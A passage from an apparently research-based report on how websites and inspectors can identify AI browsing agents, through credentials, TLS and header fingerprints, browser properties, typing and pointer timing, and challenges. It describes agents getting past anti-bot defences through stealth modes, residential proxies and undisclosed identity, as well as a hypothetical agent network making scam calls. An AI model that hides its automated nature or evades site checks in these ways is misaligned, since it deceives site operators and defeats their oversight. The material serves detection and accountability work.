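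None of this shows who is using the account. A person can complete the proof on their device and then let an agent take over. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an AI. They expect that if websites let one credential verify any number of accounts, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify accounts and pass them to bots. Limiting the number of accounts per person would make such farms smaller, and regular re-authentication would make it harder to lend a credential for long. Neither would stop one person from lending one credential to one agent, so the inspector cannot assume that a verified account is free of agents.

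People can also have legitimate reasons to lend their credentials to an agent. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could present proof that a real, unnamed person is responsible for it, and that a website could suspend that person's credential if the agent caused harm. They add that agents without such proof might come to look suspicious, because honest users would have good reason to provide it. Missing proof would be grounds for suspicion only once most honest agents carried it.

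### Following one complaint

When a service receives a complaint, it needs to know whom the credential leads to and how to cancel it.

| Design | Issuer | Contents | Who checks it | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID (Chan and colleagues) | The agent's provider | Codes for system and instance, incidents, related instances | Services the agent uses; investigators later | Services block the ID; the provider shuts the agent down |
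| Delegation (South and colleagues) | Identity provider for the user's token; the user for the permission | User, agent, permitted actions | Services that trust the identity provider | Permission expires or the user withdraws it |
| "Know your agent" (typical) | A commercial vendor | Result of the vendor's check | Subscribing services | The vendor withdraws it |
| Registry (*AICID*) | The registry, after the operator logs in | System, version, operator's ORCID | Publishers and readers | The registry would have to mark the record as withdrawn |
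| Personhood credential (Adler and colleagues) | A government or other trusted body | Proof of being a person, with a pseudonym for each site | Any site that accepts the issuer | It expires; a site can also ban the pseudonym |

Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user's agent creates several other agents, some with different providers, and directs them to make scam calls. A man loses money to one of these calls and reports it to the telephone company. If everyone involved uses instance IDs, the police can trace the call in four steps.

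1. From the call to an agent. The telephone company's record includes the ID of the agent that placed the call. The trace fails here if the company let callers connect without an ID.
2. From the agent to its provider. The ID names the provider, and the police obtain its logs, with a warrant if necessary. If someone attached a stolen ID to the call, this step leads to an innocent user.
3. From this agent to the one that created it. The logs show that the instructions came from an agent at a second provider. This link is missing if the user copied the instructions across by hand, because neither provider would have recorded a connection.
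4. From the first agent to a person. The second provider looks up the account and finds a name, and perhaps a signed delegation. If the user opened the account with false details, the police have an account but no culprit.

If the telephone company had asked only for a personhood credential, the trace would end at the company's records. The company could bar the holder from its service, but nobody could use the credential to identify the holder.

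Chan and colleagues suggest that IDs might only save time in this case, because the police could instead ask internet providers who had used the agents' network addresses. They also warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, since a wrongly accused user may lack the expertise to show that the system failed.

### What agents disclosed at the end of 2025

These designs help only if agents carry the credentials. Of the 30 agents surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, just seven had stable, published user-agent strings and address ranges that a website could check. For 16, the index found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent gets access to websites.

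Some developers argue that an agent should not be treated differently from its user. Perplexity says that an assistant fetching content for someone works "just like a human assistant". Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Browser Use went further than Perplexity by advertising that its agent could get past anti-bot systems.

Platforms that let businesses build their own agents generally leave disclosure to those businesses, which can split both responsibility and evidence between the platform and the business. For example, HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of an agent built with its Breeze tools, and the business that deploys the agent cannot inspect the underlying model. An inspector may need records from both.

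The researchers worked from public information and correspondence with developers and did not test how the agents behaved, so an agent with no documented disclosure might still identify itself. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

### Accountability against anonymity

The best argument for accountability is that victims need someone to hold responsible. Suspending an account does little for someone who has lost their savings. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that proposals to make people liable for their agents depend on identifying those people, which a personhood credential alone does not allow. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. That customer knew whose chatbot it was, but the victim of an anonymous agent would have nobody to sue.

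The best argument for anonymity is that records kept to catch scammers would also help a repressive government find its critics. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could force providers to reveal their users and that attackers could steal the records linking IDs to accounts. Even without a name, the times and details of an agent's activity might identify its user. Requiring a court order to open the records would help, but only if future governments respect that rule. With unlinkable credentials, providers have no such link to hand over. Identity requirements can also exclude people without official identification, of whom there are around 850 million, according to a figure that Adler and colleagues cite.

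Chan and colleagues recommend trying IDs where agents can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions or when contacting people, while still letting agents without IDs use services. This seems a sensible compromise, because someone who loses money to an agent has a much stronger claim to know who sent it than a website whose public pages it has read. But the inspector's rule covers agents that run for days without approval, whatever they do in that time. Under this compromise, an agent that only read during those days would never have to show an ID.

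## Technical traces in the connection and the browser

Signature checks can't classify visitors who don't identify themselves, and most of those visitors are people. But every visit carries details about the computer and software behind it. The server always receives the network address first, then the message that opens the encrypted connection, then the headers of the page request. A script in the page can afterwards collect properties of the browser, such as the screen size. In *Fingerprinting*, a post for France's data protection regulator, Darous (2026) explains that such details can characterise a machine and help a site block bots. They can also single out a person's machine, which makes privacy law relevant.

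In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested how well these details identify AI agents. They built ten small honeypot websites, one open and nine behind various defences. Each page showed a running clock and a fresh identifier, and agents had to submit the identifier in a form to prove that they had used the live page.

In January and February 2026, the researchers sent twelve tools to these sites. Six were agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. The others were three simple download tools and three programs that control a browser from a script. The researchers also made 40 visits by hand. Of the 1,449 visits, 1,383 were usable. All the agents left traces, including some that got past every defence.

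### The network address and its owner

Every public network address belongs to an organisation's network, and anyone can look up which organisation it is. People at home usually connect through an internet provider. A cloud agent connects from a data centre unless its provider arranges otherwise, and few people browse from data centres. Commercial services also rate addresses by their history of abuse. Earlier research cited in *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that some sites drop connections or change their content when an address has a poor reputation. Sites may therefore treat the same agent differently depending on the network it uses.

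Fayolle and colleagues looked up their visitors' IP addresses with a reputation service. It classed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as hosting infrastructure, as expected for a cloud agent. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern each connected through more than 30 networks, and the service classed no more than 2% of their addresses as hosting. Both companies advertise residential proxies, which pass traffic through household connections. Local agents and human visitors used the researchers' own connection.

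A data-centre address therefore deserves a closer look, but it doesn't prove that a visitor is an AI agent, because some people browse through a VPN or company network that uses one. A household address doesn't rule out an agent either.

### The opening message of the encrypted connection

Before a browser and a server can encrypt their traffic, they have to agree on how. Under TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, the browser starts with an unencrypted message called the Client Hello. It lists the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) that the browser supports.

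This list depends on the software that writes it. Chrome and Firefox use different TLS libraries, and a simple scraper often uses a third. Jarad and Bicakci (2026) explain in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* that lightweight bots can therefore stand out before they request a page.

JA4, released in 2023, condenses the Client Hello into a short string. The string has three parts separated by underscores, as APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes. Peakhour, a security vendor, explains how to read the first part, using a standard example that begins with t13d1516h2. The table shows this example beside the string that Fayolle and colleagues recorded for ChatGPT Agent, which begins with t13d2812h2.

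| Meaning | Standard example | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Type of connection | t (TCP, the older type) | t |
| TLS version | 13 (version 1.3) | 13 |
| Whether the message names the site | d (it does) | d |
| Number of cipher suites | 15 | 28 |
| Number of extensions | 16 | 12 |
| Web protocol on offer | h2 (HTTP/2) | h2 |

The other two parts are codes computed from the lists themselves, so two visitors with the same counts can still have different fingerprints. JA4 replaced an older method, JA3, which, according to Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, worked poorly with newer protocols such as QUIC, a faster alternative to TCP.

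JA4 works well for detecting software that only pretends to be a browser. An agent that drives a real copy of Chrome sends Chrome's real message, so there is no mismatch for JA4 to detect. In Fayolle and colleagues' data, the local agents that used Chrome mostly had the same JA4 values as people using Chrome.

One browser can also produce several fingerprints. The 20 human visits with Chrome all used the same version but produced three JA4 values, because the message changes when the browser switches to QUIC or resumes an earlier session. Updates can change it too.

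Some differences between agents' connections come from the computer the agent runs on. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents 30 times each on a test site and found that two of them, Browser Use and Skyvern, listed their cipher suites in a different order from the other four. Chrome orders the suites by whether the processor can speed up a particular encryption method, so the researchers conclude that the difference probably reflects the machines the agents ran on.

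Their results also show that a list of known fingerprints can quickly become misleading. The agent they label ChatGPT sent the usual Chrome-like message on about 98% of its connections, but ChatGPT Agent never sent it in the earlier study. The product may have changed between the studies, or the two teams may have run it in different browsers. An inspector's list should therefore record the date and the setup along with the product's name.

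### Measuring how distinctive a trace is

Fayolle and colleagues use a measure called the V-score to show how strongly a particular value, such as one JA4 string, characterises a tool:

V-score = (share of the tool's visits with the value) × (1 − share of all other visits with the value)

A score of 1 means that every visit by the tool has the value and no other visit does. ChatGPT Agent's JA4 scores 1.

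Claude for Chrome is a less clear case. Its most common JA4 appears on 75 of its 124 visits (0.60) and on 151 of the roughly 1,250 other visits (0.12). The V-score is therefore 0.60 × (1 − 0.12), or 0.53.

That is less useful than it may look, because most of the "other visits" came from other automated tools. Nine of the 20 human visits with Chrome had the same JA4, a share of 0.45. The value is only about 1.3 times as common with Claude as with a person using Chrome, so it hardly helps the inspector tell the two apart. A V-score depends on the mix of visitors in the comparison, and the mix on real websites includes many more people.

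### Headers that contradict each other

A browser attaches headers to each request. Besides the user-agent string, Chrome sends client hints, which give its name and version separately, and fetch metadata, which describes what the request is for and how it started. In an unmodified browser, these headers are consistent. If someone changes one and leaves the rest alone, the server may receive a combination that no ordinary browser would send. The server can detect this mismatch without any earlier record of the agent.

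Kang and colleagues found several such contradictions. In 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, the user-agent string did not match the client hints. The string usually identified the browser as Microsoft's Edge, while the hints identified it as headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window. Browser Use had impossible fetch metadata in 89% of its requests, although they looked more ordinary at first glance. One such error is a request for an embedded image whose metadata indicates that it did not come from any page.

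The 89% may be too high, because one of the rules behind it seems too strict. It counts a page load as an error unless the headers show that a user triggered it, but scripts can also open pages. Nearly every page load by every agent also had its headers in a new order, which the researchers attribute to the agents' reasoning. That explanation is doubtful, since the browser normally writes the headers, not the model. The logging software might have shuffled them, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

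Skyvern's headers had none of the main contradictions, so a check for consistency would have missed it.

Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart the six agents, people and three crawlers. It was right 82.0% of the time using only headers and 76.7% using only TLS features. With either set of features, it recognised none of Gemini's visits, because Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT looked nearly identical. The researchers suggest that the three share infrastructure. The researchers may also have run all three models in the same kind of browser, which would make their traffic look alike too.

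These traces come from the browser setup and reveal little about the model. Fayolle and colleagues found that swapping the model behind a tool did not significantly change its JA4 fingerprint.

The same classifier recognised people from TLS features with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.966, but apparently it did so partly by recognising the one laptop that all 30 participants had used to protect their privacy. When the researchers removed features that could identify the machine or its network, the score fell to 0.836.

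### Screen size, processor cores and other browser properties

Scripts can read a browser's screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores, and whether sites may use the camera or send notifications. These values usually match a retail computer when the browser runs on a person's machine, but in the cloud they describe a virtual machine that an engineer configured, sometimes with unusual settings. In Fayolle and colleagues' study, ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels on every visit, and no other tool had that screen size.

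In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) sent seven agents to their own site and found the same two values for ChatGPT Agent. Meta's Manus, the other cloud agent they tested, consistently reported six cores and no installed fonts. The ChatGPT Agent values are decent evidence for the period they cover because two independent teams found them, though OpenAI could change both values at any time.

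Browser properties can also contradict the headers. Crawl4AI named an old version of Chrome in its user-agent string, but a script could read the true version from the browser. The scripted automation programs were even easier to catch because their browsers set a flag that lets the page detect that software is in control.

Commercial detectors use many of the same properties, and bots can evade them. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Munir and colleagues (2024) found that DataDome's script read properties including the automation flag, the plugins and the colour depth of the screen. They also identified a combination of ordinary-looking properties that appeared in 44,168 bot requests, all of which evaded DataDome.

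A site has to collect browser properties during the visit. An ordinary server log doesn't record the screen size or the number of processor cores. If the inspector asks for records months later, the most informative ones may never have existed.

### Accuracy by layer

To compare the layers, Fayolle and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the tool behind each visit, with "human" as one possible answer. They excluded the simple download tools, which cannot run scripts, leaving 1,370 visits. They trained each classifier on 80% of these visits and tested it on the other 20%, then averaged the results over ten different random splits.

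| Information available to the classifier | Share of visits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| TLS fingerprint (JA4) | 0.454 |
| Network address and its owner | 0.596 |
| Address and TLS together | 0.806 |
| Browser properties | 0.931 |
| All layers | 0.993 |

IP addresses and TLS fingerprints identify agents poorly on their own but much better together, because they fail on different tools. For example, cloud Browser Use and Skyvern connect from varied addresses but have fairly stable TLS fingerprints. With browser properties, the only notable confusion was between two cloud modes of Browser Use.

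### Cloud agents and local agents

When the classifier used both address and TLS data, it identified the cloud agents perfectly but still confused the local ones. A cloud provider tends to run many copies of one virtual machine, so its agent looks much the same on every visit and unlike most people's computers. A local agent leaves largely the same traces as its user, and Claude for Chrome even shared cookies with the researchers' own visits.

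ChatGPT Agent was one of the easiest agents to recognise in the study, but it also signs its requests, so connection and browser traces add the least information about it. An inspector needs these traces most for agents such as Claude for Chrome.

Browser properties also seemed to distinguish the local agents from the human visitors, but this may be partly a coincidence of the test setup. The most characteristic screen size was 2560 × 1440 for the human visits and 1920 × 1080 for Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw. Half of the human visits used Firefox, while none of the local agents did. Fayolle and colleagues also list browser version, permissions, core count and cookies as distinguishing properties of Claude for Chrome, but most of these probably depend on the user's computer and would change with a different user.

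Wang and colleagues' classifier did less well, with an F1 score of 0.82 using browser properties alone. On the same Mac, Claude, Browser Use and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser had identical fingerprints. The classifier labelled all three as Atlas, because Atlas had produced that fingerprint most often in the training data. People and agents never shared a fingerprint in this study, but the human participants had used their own computers. The researchers warn that people and agents could well share fingerprints in practice. This seems almost certain to happen if a person and a local agent take turns in the same browser.

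### Why "stealth" settings often backfired

Some tools offer settings meant to hide automation, but in Fayolle and colleagues' tests these often made the tool easier to spot. Browser Use's ordinary cloud mode connected through IP addresses with a good reputation, while 98% of the addresses its stealth mode used had a record of abuse. The researchers could not tell whether this was a mistake. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed several headers and browser properties, setting one to a permission state that does not exist in the standard. Neither stealth mode changed the tool's TLS fingerprint much.

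These results illustrate that a false value disguises an agent well only if it agrees with everything else the server can see and is common among real visitors. According to Wang and colleagues, Skyvern's local version reported a New York time zone and the same screen size on both a Mac and a Linux computer. Neither value is unusual, but values that stay the same on every computer can become a fingerprint for the agent.

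The finding does not show that concealment generally fails, because it rests mainly on two products as they were in February 2026, and their developers could change them after reading the study. Kang and colleagues expect that an operator who alters only some of the layers will usually leave inconsistencies, but they did not test this against anyone trying to avoid detection.

### Agents that are not on the list

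All of these classifiers choose from a fixed list, so they match an agent that nobody has studied to the most similar entry. If the agent is privately built and drives an ordinary browser on an ordinary computer, that entry may well be "human".

The inspector cannot tell from the 99.3% accuracy how often this would happen, because every tool in the test was also in the training data. The random split made the task even easier by putting visits by the same tool, from the same machines and in the same month, in both the training and test data. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their classifier even on new versions of the agents it was trained on.

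Martin (2026) describes a similar problem in website fingerprinting, where an eavesdropper tries to infer from encrypted traffic which site someone is visiting. Researchers usually train such systems on traffic from scripted browsers, which has led them to severely overestimate the systems' accuracy. Traffic from agents that follow one prompt on a test site may be just as unrepresentative.

The human data in Fayolle and colleagues' test is more limited than the agent data. The researchers made all 40 human visits themselves, on two Linux laptops, and each round of testing included only about eight of them. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on 40 independent human visits, its false positive rate could still be around 7%, which would mean wrongly flagging 70,000 out of a million human visitors. The researchers also ran the tools in their default configurations, except for turning on the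 stealth modes. They caution that the results may not extend to other browsers, operating systems or hardware, and several of the tools changed noticeably during the four-month study.

They also applied their method to the uninvited traffic that reached the sites between January and May, outside the weeks of active testing. They found no clear match with any of the six agents, which did not surprise them because most of this traffic came from crawlers and security scanners. An inspector who got the same result could conclude that these six agents had probably not visited in their usual form, but could not rule out visits by other agents or by the same six in a different form.

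A more informative test would exclude one agent entirely from the training data and measure how often the classifier still flags it as automated. The test would use computers the classifier has never seen and include a large, varied group of people. When a vendor quotes an accuracy figure, the inspector should ask which agents were missing from the training data and whose computers the human visitors used.

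Checks for contradictions avoid part of this problem because they do not need a list. They catch altered or badly assembled software, including some that nobody has seen before, but they may also flag a person whose privacy extension changes what the browser reports. They will miss an agent in an unmodified browser. For such agents, Wang and colleagues found much stronger evidence in how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

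## Traces in typing, clicking and timing

An agent that runs in its user's own browser leaves almost the same connection and browser traces as the user, but it operates the page differently. A person shopping for headphones moves the mouse to the search box, types at an uneven pace and scrolls while reading. An agent may enter the whole search term at once, then pause while its model chooses the next step.

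### How a page records a visitor's actions

When a visitor presses a key, moves the pointer or scrolls, the browser generates an event that a script in the page can record with its time. A key press produces one event when the key goes down and another when it comes up, so the site can calculate how long the visitor held each key and the gap before the next. Pointer events include positions, from which the site can calculate the length and curvature of the path. Other events show that the visitor pasted text or that the contents of a field changed. If a field changes without a key press or a paste, software probably filled it in, though it may be a person's password manager.

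Kang and colleagues built a logger of this kind for their study of six agents. It recorded the pointer's position at most once every 16 milliseconds and held the events in the browser's memory, usually until the visitor left the page or hid the tab. Sending them sooner would have added requests to the traffic the researchers wanted to measure.

As with browser properties, a site has to collect these events during the visit, and it may keep only the bot score it computes from them.

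### Why an agent's rhythm differs from a person's

Most browser agents work in a loop. The harness sends the model a screenshot or text version of the page, the model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out. The page records no actions while the model works, then often records a burst of them within a few milliseconds. Kang and colleagues found that ChatGPT acted in rapid bursts with long pauses between them. AutoGen had the longest gaps between events of the six agents they studied, probably because it calls its model for every action.

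How an agent reads a page also affects its behaviour. If it reads the page's code, it can locate a button and go straight to it, even if the button is off the screen. If it works from screenshots, it has to scroll, look and scroll again. Wang and colleagues found that Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped to the right place, while Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in separate steps.

Kang and colleagues tested agents with a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Both read the page's structure instead of relying mainly on screenshots, so they could probably find the button while it was hidden.

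### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues gave seven agents three tasks on their own website: booking a flight, putting keyboards in a shopping cart and replying to a forum thread. Each agent made 1,000 runs. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks in 546 sessions.

The table compares the typing of people and of the four agents that pressed individual keys. The last column is calculated from the averages, for ten key presses and nine gaps.

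| Visitor | Average time a key stayed down | Average gap before the next key | Time to type "headphones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 ms | 120 ms | 2.1 seconds |
| Manus | 53 ms | 1.4 ms | 0.54 seconds |
| Skyvern | 11 ms | 9.5 ms | 0.20 seconds |
| Browser Use | 10 ms | 5.3 ms | 0.15 seconds |
| Claude | 0.9 ms | 0.6 ms | 0.01 seconds |

The agents also typed far more evenly than people. The gaps between key presses had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 79 ms for people and below 1 ms for every agent. People often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one.

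ChatGPT Agent, Comet and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser pasted text instead of typing it. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows paste shortcut even when its browser reported running on a Mac, which uses a different shortcut. Claude normally filled in fields without pressing any keys. It typed only in the forum task, where the prompt prohibited all the agents from pasting, and it was the only agent that changed its method in response.

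With all seven agents, the pointer jumped from one click to the next, whereas people left a continuous path across the page. This difference was one of the strongest signals for telling agents from people. Kang and colleagues measured more than 150 pixels of pointer travel by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on one page, but a few jumps between clicks could add up to that.

Scrolling was less reliable. People generally scrolled farther and for longer than agents did, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures.

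### How accurately behaviour identified the agents

All three studies in this section report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60 of Comet's 100 visits and wrongly labels 15 other visits as Comet. Its precision is 0.8 (60/75), its recall is 0.6 (60/100), and its F1 is 0.69. A perfect classifier scores 1. The macro F1 is the average of all the agents' F1 scores, weighted equally.

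Wang and colleagues trained their classifier, FP-Agent, to identify each visitor as a human or one of the seven agents. They first tested it on new visits for the same three tasks, then trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Information available | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser properties | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
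| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The last column is closer to what an inspector would face, because a real shop's pages differ from those in any test. Detection from behaviour alone did worst on the flight booking, which had date pickers and menus that the other tasks lacked. The scores also count mistaking one agent for another as an error, so an F1 of 0.63 does not mean that a third of the agents passed as people.

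The students did not represent everyone who uses the web. Phone users have no pointer to move, and people who navigate by keyboard may not leave a pointer path either. A shop that treated a missing path as proof of an agent could mistake people in both groups for agents.

The classifier's score levelled off after about three minutes of behaviour, or about one minute when it could also use browser properties.

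### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues compared FP-Agent with Cloudflare's free bot protection for websites. They switched on two controls, one that blocks particular AI crawlers and assistants, and another that blocks AI bots in general. FP-Agent identified all seven agents. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks.

Cloudflare blocked some requests connected with Claude and Comet, but these came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, not from the agents on the researchers' machines. It also blocked some of ChatGPT's requests without stopping the agent. Cloudflare's directory listed Manus as a verified bot, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself.

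The comparison favours FP-Agent, which had been trained on the same agents and on the same site. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid bot management, and Cloudflare had not yet launched the behavioural detection it now offers. A site that relied on the free controls in early 2026 would probably have missed most of these agents.

### Why browser fingerprints did worse than in the earlier study

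With browser properties alone, FP-Agent did worse than Fayolle and colleagues' classifier, probably because of the agents and computers used. Wang and colleagues ran five local agents on the same few machines, and three of these agents reported each machine's properties unchanged.

More of the tools in Fayolle and colleagues' test ran on unusual cloud machines or altered what the browser reported. Both results are consistent with the idea that browser properties identify a computer and its settings. Checking these properties works well for detecting a cloud agent but badly for an agent on its user's laptop, where behaviour is most useful.

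### How soon a site can tell

Kang and colleagues tested how accuracy grows during a visit. Their system, MARK, combines behaviour with request timing, connection details and headers. The agents and human participants visited the same seven pages.

Given the behaviour from a complete session, the classifier identified every agent and every person correctly. The researchers left their three crawlers out of this test because crawlers run no scripts and so produce no behavioural data. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences between them must come from their harnesses.

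The test site may have made the classifier's task easier. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last exercise in all 30 runs, and the classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened. The human participants also had instructions, such as not returning to a page. Visitors to a real shop follow no fixed route, so the classifier would not have these clues there.

After three requests, MARK's macro F1 was just above 60%. Loading a single page may take more than three requests, since a browser fetches images and scripts separately. At this stage, connection details and headers provided most of the evidence, and behaviour became more useful as actions accumulated. Many agents may leave before they have taken enough actions, or do little that a script can measure. Pogorelec reports that in a sample of 281,627 agent visits from the security firm Cequence, 85% only read pages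 or compared products.

Request timing did poorly on its own. Its macro F1 was about 0.30 after the first few requests, and even with complete sessions its F1 for recognising people was 0.54. This is a problem for the inspector, because request times are the only timing data in an ordinary server log.

### Identifying the model behind an agent

Enforcing a rule that bars certain models requires identifying which model is driving an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website can do this, assuming it already knows that the visitor is an agent. They ran 14 models in the same harness, Midscene.js, on two sets of questions to answer from Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon. A script recorded the agents' clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes.

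The highest F1 score the researchers report, 0.96, is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The average across all 14 models was 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the task set, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The most useful clues were the time before the first action and the length and variability of the pauses between actions.

The scores dropped when the test conditions differed from the training conditions.

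| Training and test conditions | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Same harness and task set, 14 models | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| A different task set on the same website | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| A different website | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| A different harness, six models | 0.10 to 0.21 (guessing gives 0.17) |
| Training on both harnesses, six models | 0.74 to 0.81 |

The harness determines which actions a model can take and how it takes them, so the classifier learns to recognise a model in a particular harness. To enforce a ban on one model, a site would need example sessions from that model in every harness people might use with it. The site could collect these for popular open-source harnesses but not for private ones.

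The classifier also struggled with models left out of its training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could distinguish that model's visits from those of known models. AUROC, the measure they used, is here the chance that the classifier rates a random visit from the left-out model as less familiar than a random visit from a known one. Guessing gives 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and the highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of questions. Seed-2.0-Lite was usually among the easiest models to identify when it was included in training, but it scored only 0.38 on one of the shopping sets when it was left out. An inspector who relied on this classifier might therefore attribute a new model's visits to a known one.

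Identifying a model also takes a long visit. The average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. The results held up fairly well when Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the software that served three of the models. They did not vary the hardware or server location, either of which could change the timing.

### When agents act more like people

None of the three teams tested an agent built to imitate a person's typing and pointer movements, so the evidence on how long these signals will last is indirect. Lugoloobi and colleagues came closest by adding random delays between an agent's actions. Longer delays made their original classifier worse at identifying the model. After they retrained it on sessions with delays, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where the agent clicked and which kinds of keys it pressed.

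Telling agents to follow a standard browsing procedure produced a similar result. In a test with four models, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining.

Retraining takes only about three seconds for all 14 models, but it requires sessions whose source is known. A network firm can produce these for a popular agent by running the agent itself, but not for a private agent it has never identified. The experiment also concerned telling one model from another, so it does not show that a detector could recover if agents became harder to tell from people.

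Wang and colleagues expect the differences between agents and people to shrink as agents improve. Traces can also be easy to change. In their forum task, one instruction in the prompt was enough to make Claude press keys.

### Sessions that pass between a person and an agent

On 13 July 2026, Cloudflare began rolling out Precursor, a script that tracks a visitor's behaviour throughout a session and keeps updating the visitor's bot score (Cloudflare, *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection*, 2026). Its signals include mouse movements and keyboard timing (InfoQ, *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis*, 2026). According to Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor*, a single check on arrival may miss modern automation because it can increasingly look legitimate in short bursts.

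Lee and Elmore counted 206 million Precursor evaluations in 24 hours, across 73,438 zones (a zone is roughly one website). They found that suspicious behaviour often begins in the middle of a session. They also report, based on Precursor's data, that control often passes between people and agents. For example, a customer might browse a shop herself and then let an assistant handle the checkout.

Lee and Elmore do not say in what share of sessions control passes between the user and an agent, how they confirmed who was in control, or how often Precursor is wrong. Their finding is still plausible, because a local agent works in the same browser as its user and either can take over at any time.

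Sessions that mix human and agent activity are a problem for the classifiers described above, which were trained and tested on sessions that each came from only one kind of visitor. If a person browses for ten minutes and an agent then spends twenty seconds at the checkout, nearly all the recorded behaviour is human. A site could score short stretches of the session separately, but each stretch would contain fewer events, and Kang's and Lugoloobi's teams both found that accuracy was poor with few events.

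A mixed session can help the inspector work out whether an agent ran for days without approval. A stretch of human typing suggests that someone was at the computer at that moment, but it does not show that this person reviewed what the agent had done or approved its next steps.

### Patterns across many visits

Some evidence appears only when a site compares many visits. Pogorelec reports that behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a global consumer brand in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. These attempts may not have involved AI agents, but an agent that works slowly could also score too low on each visit to be detected.

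The disguised stream at the telecom carrier, which began the day after a personal agent launched, is a clearer example. A new browser version went from almost none of the stream to around 98% in about 48 hours. People's browsers update at different times, depending partly on when people restart them, but a company that runs its own cloud browsers can replace them all at once.

The stream's sign-ins also passed multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). The visitors therefore had access to customers' accounts and second factors, probably because the customers had asked the agent to act for them. More than 270,000 of the stream's transactions were scored as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

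An inspector could look for the same pattern months later, because the user-agent string in an ordinary server log usually includes the browser version. She would calculate the new version's share of daily visits in the suspected stream and in all other traffic, then compare how fast each share rose. She would not need a script in the page or a record of anyone's typing.

She would, however, first need another way to pick out the stream, such as its network addresses or the pages it visits, because its sudden update could be too small to notice among all of a large carrier's traffic. An employer that updates all its staff's computers together could also produce the same jump. Local agents would not produce one, because their users' browsers update separately.

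The jump also does not show which company runs the browsers. The stream's start date suggests that the traffic came from the newly launched agent, but that evidence is circumstantial, and the account relies on data from Cequence, which sells bot detection. To confirm the link, the inspector could ask the agent's provider when it updated its browsers and whether its records show visits to the carrier.

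## Challenges and traps for unidentified visitors

When a visitor's connection, browser and behaviour leave doubt about whether it is an agent, a website can test it with a challenge or a trap. A challenge requires the visitor to do something before continuing. A trap is something that people would normally not notice or want, and the site records which visitors interact with it.

### Puzzles, invisible scoring and proof-of-work

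A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the squares of a picture that contain a bus. Solving one was decent evidence that a visitor was a person when scripts could not interpret pictures, but many AI agents run on models that can. Fayolle and colleagues add that some bot operators use "CAPTCHA farms", where poorly paid workers solve the puzzles.

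Invisible scoring requires no action from the visitor. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, computes a score from signals such as pointer movements, cookies and browsing behaviour. The score measures how closely the visitor resembles an ordinary user, so it relies on the same kinds of traces as fingerprinting and has the same difficulty with local agents. Cloudflare's Turnstile also works in the background but can show a challenge if it flags the visit.

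Proof-of-work requires the visitor's computer to do a set amount of work, but does not test whether the visitor is human. In a typical scheme, the site sends a random string, and the browser looks for a number that, combined with the string, gives a hash (a code computed from the data) starting with several zeros. Trial and error is the only practical way to find such a number. Each character of the hash has 16 possible values, so four leading zeros take 16⁴, or 65,536, tries on average. The site can check the answer with one calculation.

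A computer that makes a million tries a second would take about 0.07 seconds to complete the calculation for one page, and 18 hours for a million pages if each needed its own calculation. This may deter someone who wants to copy a whole catalogue, but it won't stop an agent that is buying one pair of headphones.

### Which agents passed which defences

All the agents in Fayolle and colleagues' study got past robots.txt and a user-agent filter. The table shows the results for the other individual defences.

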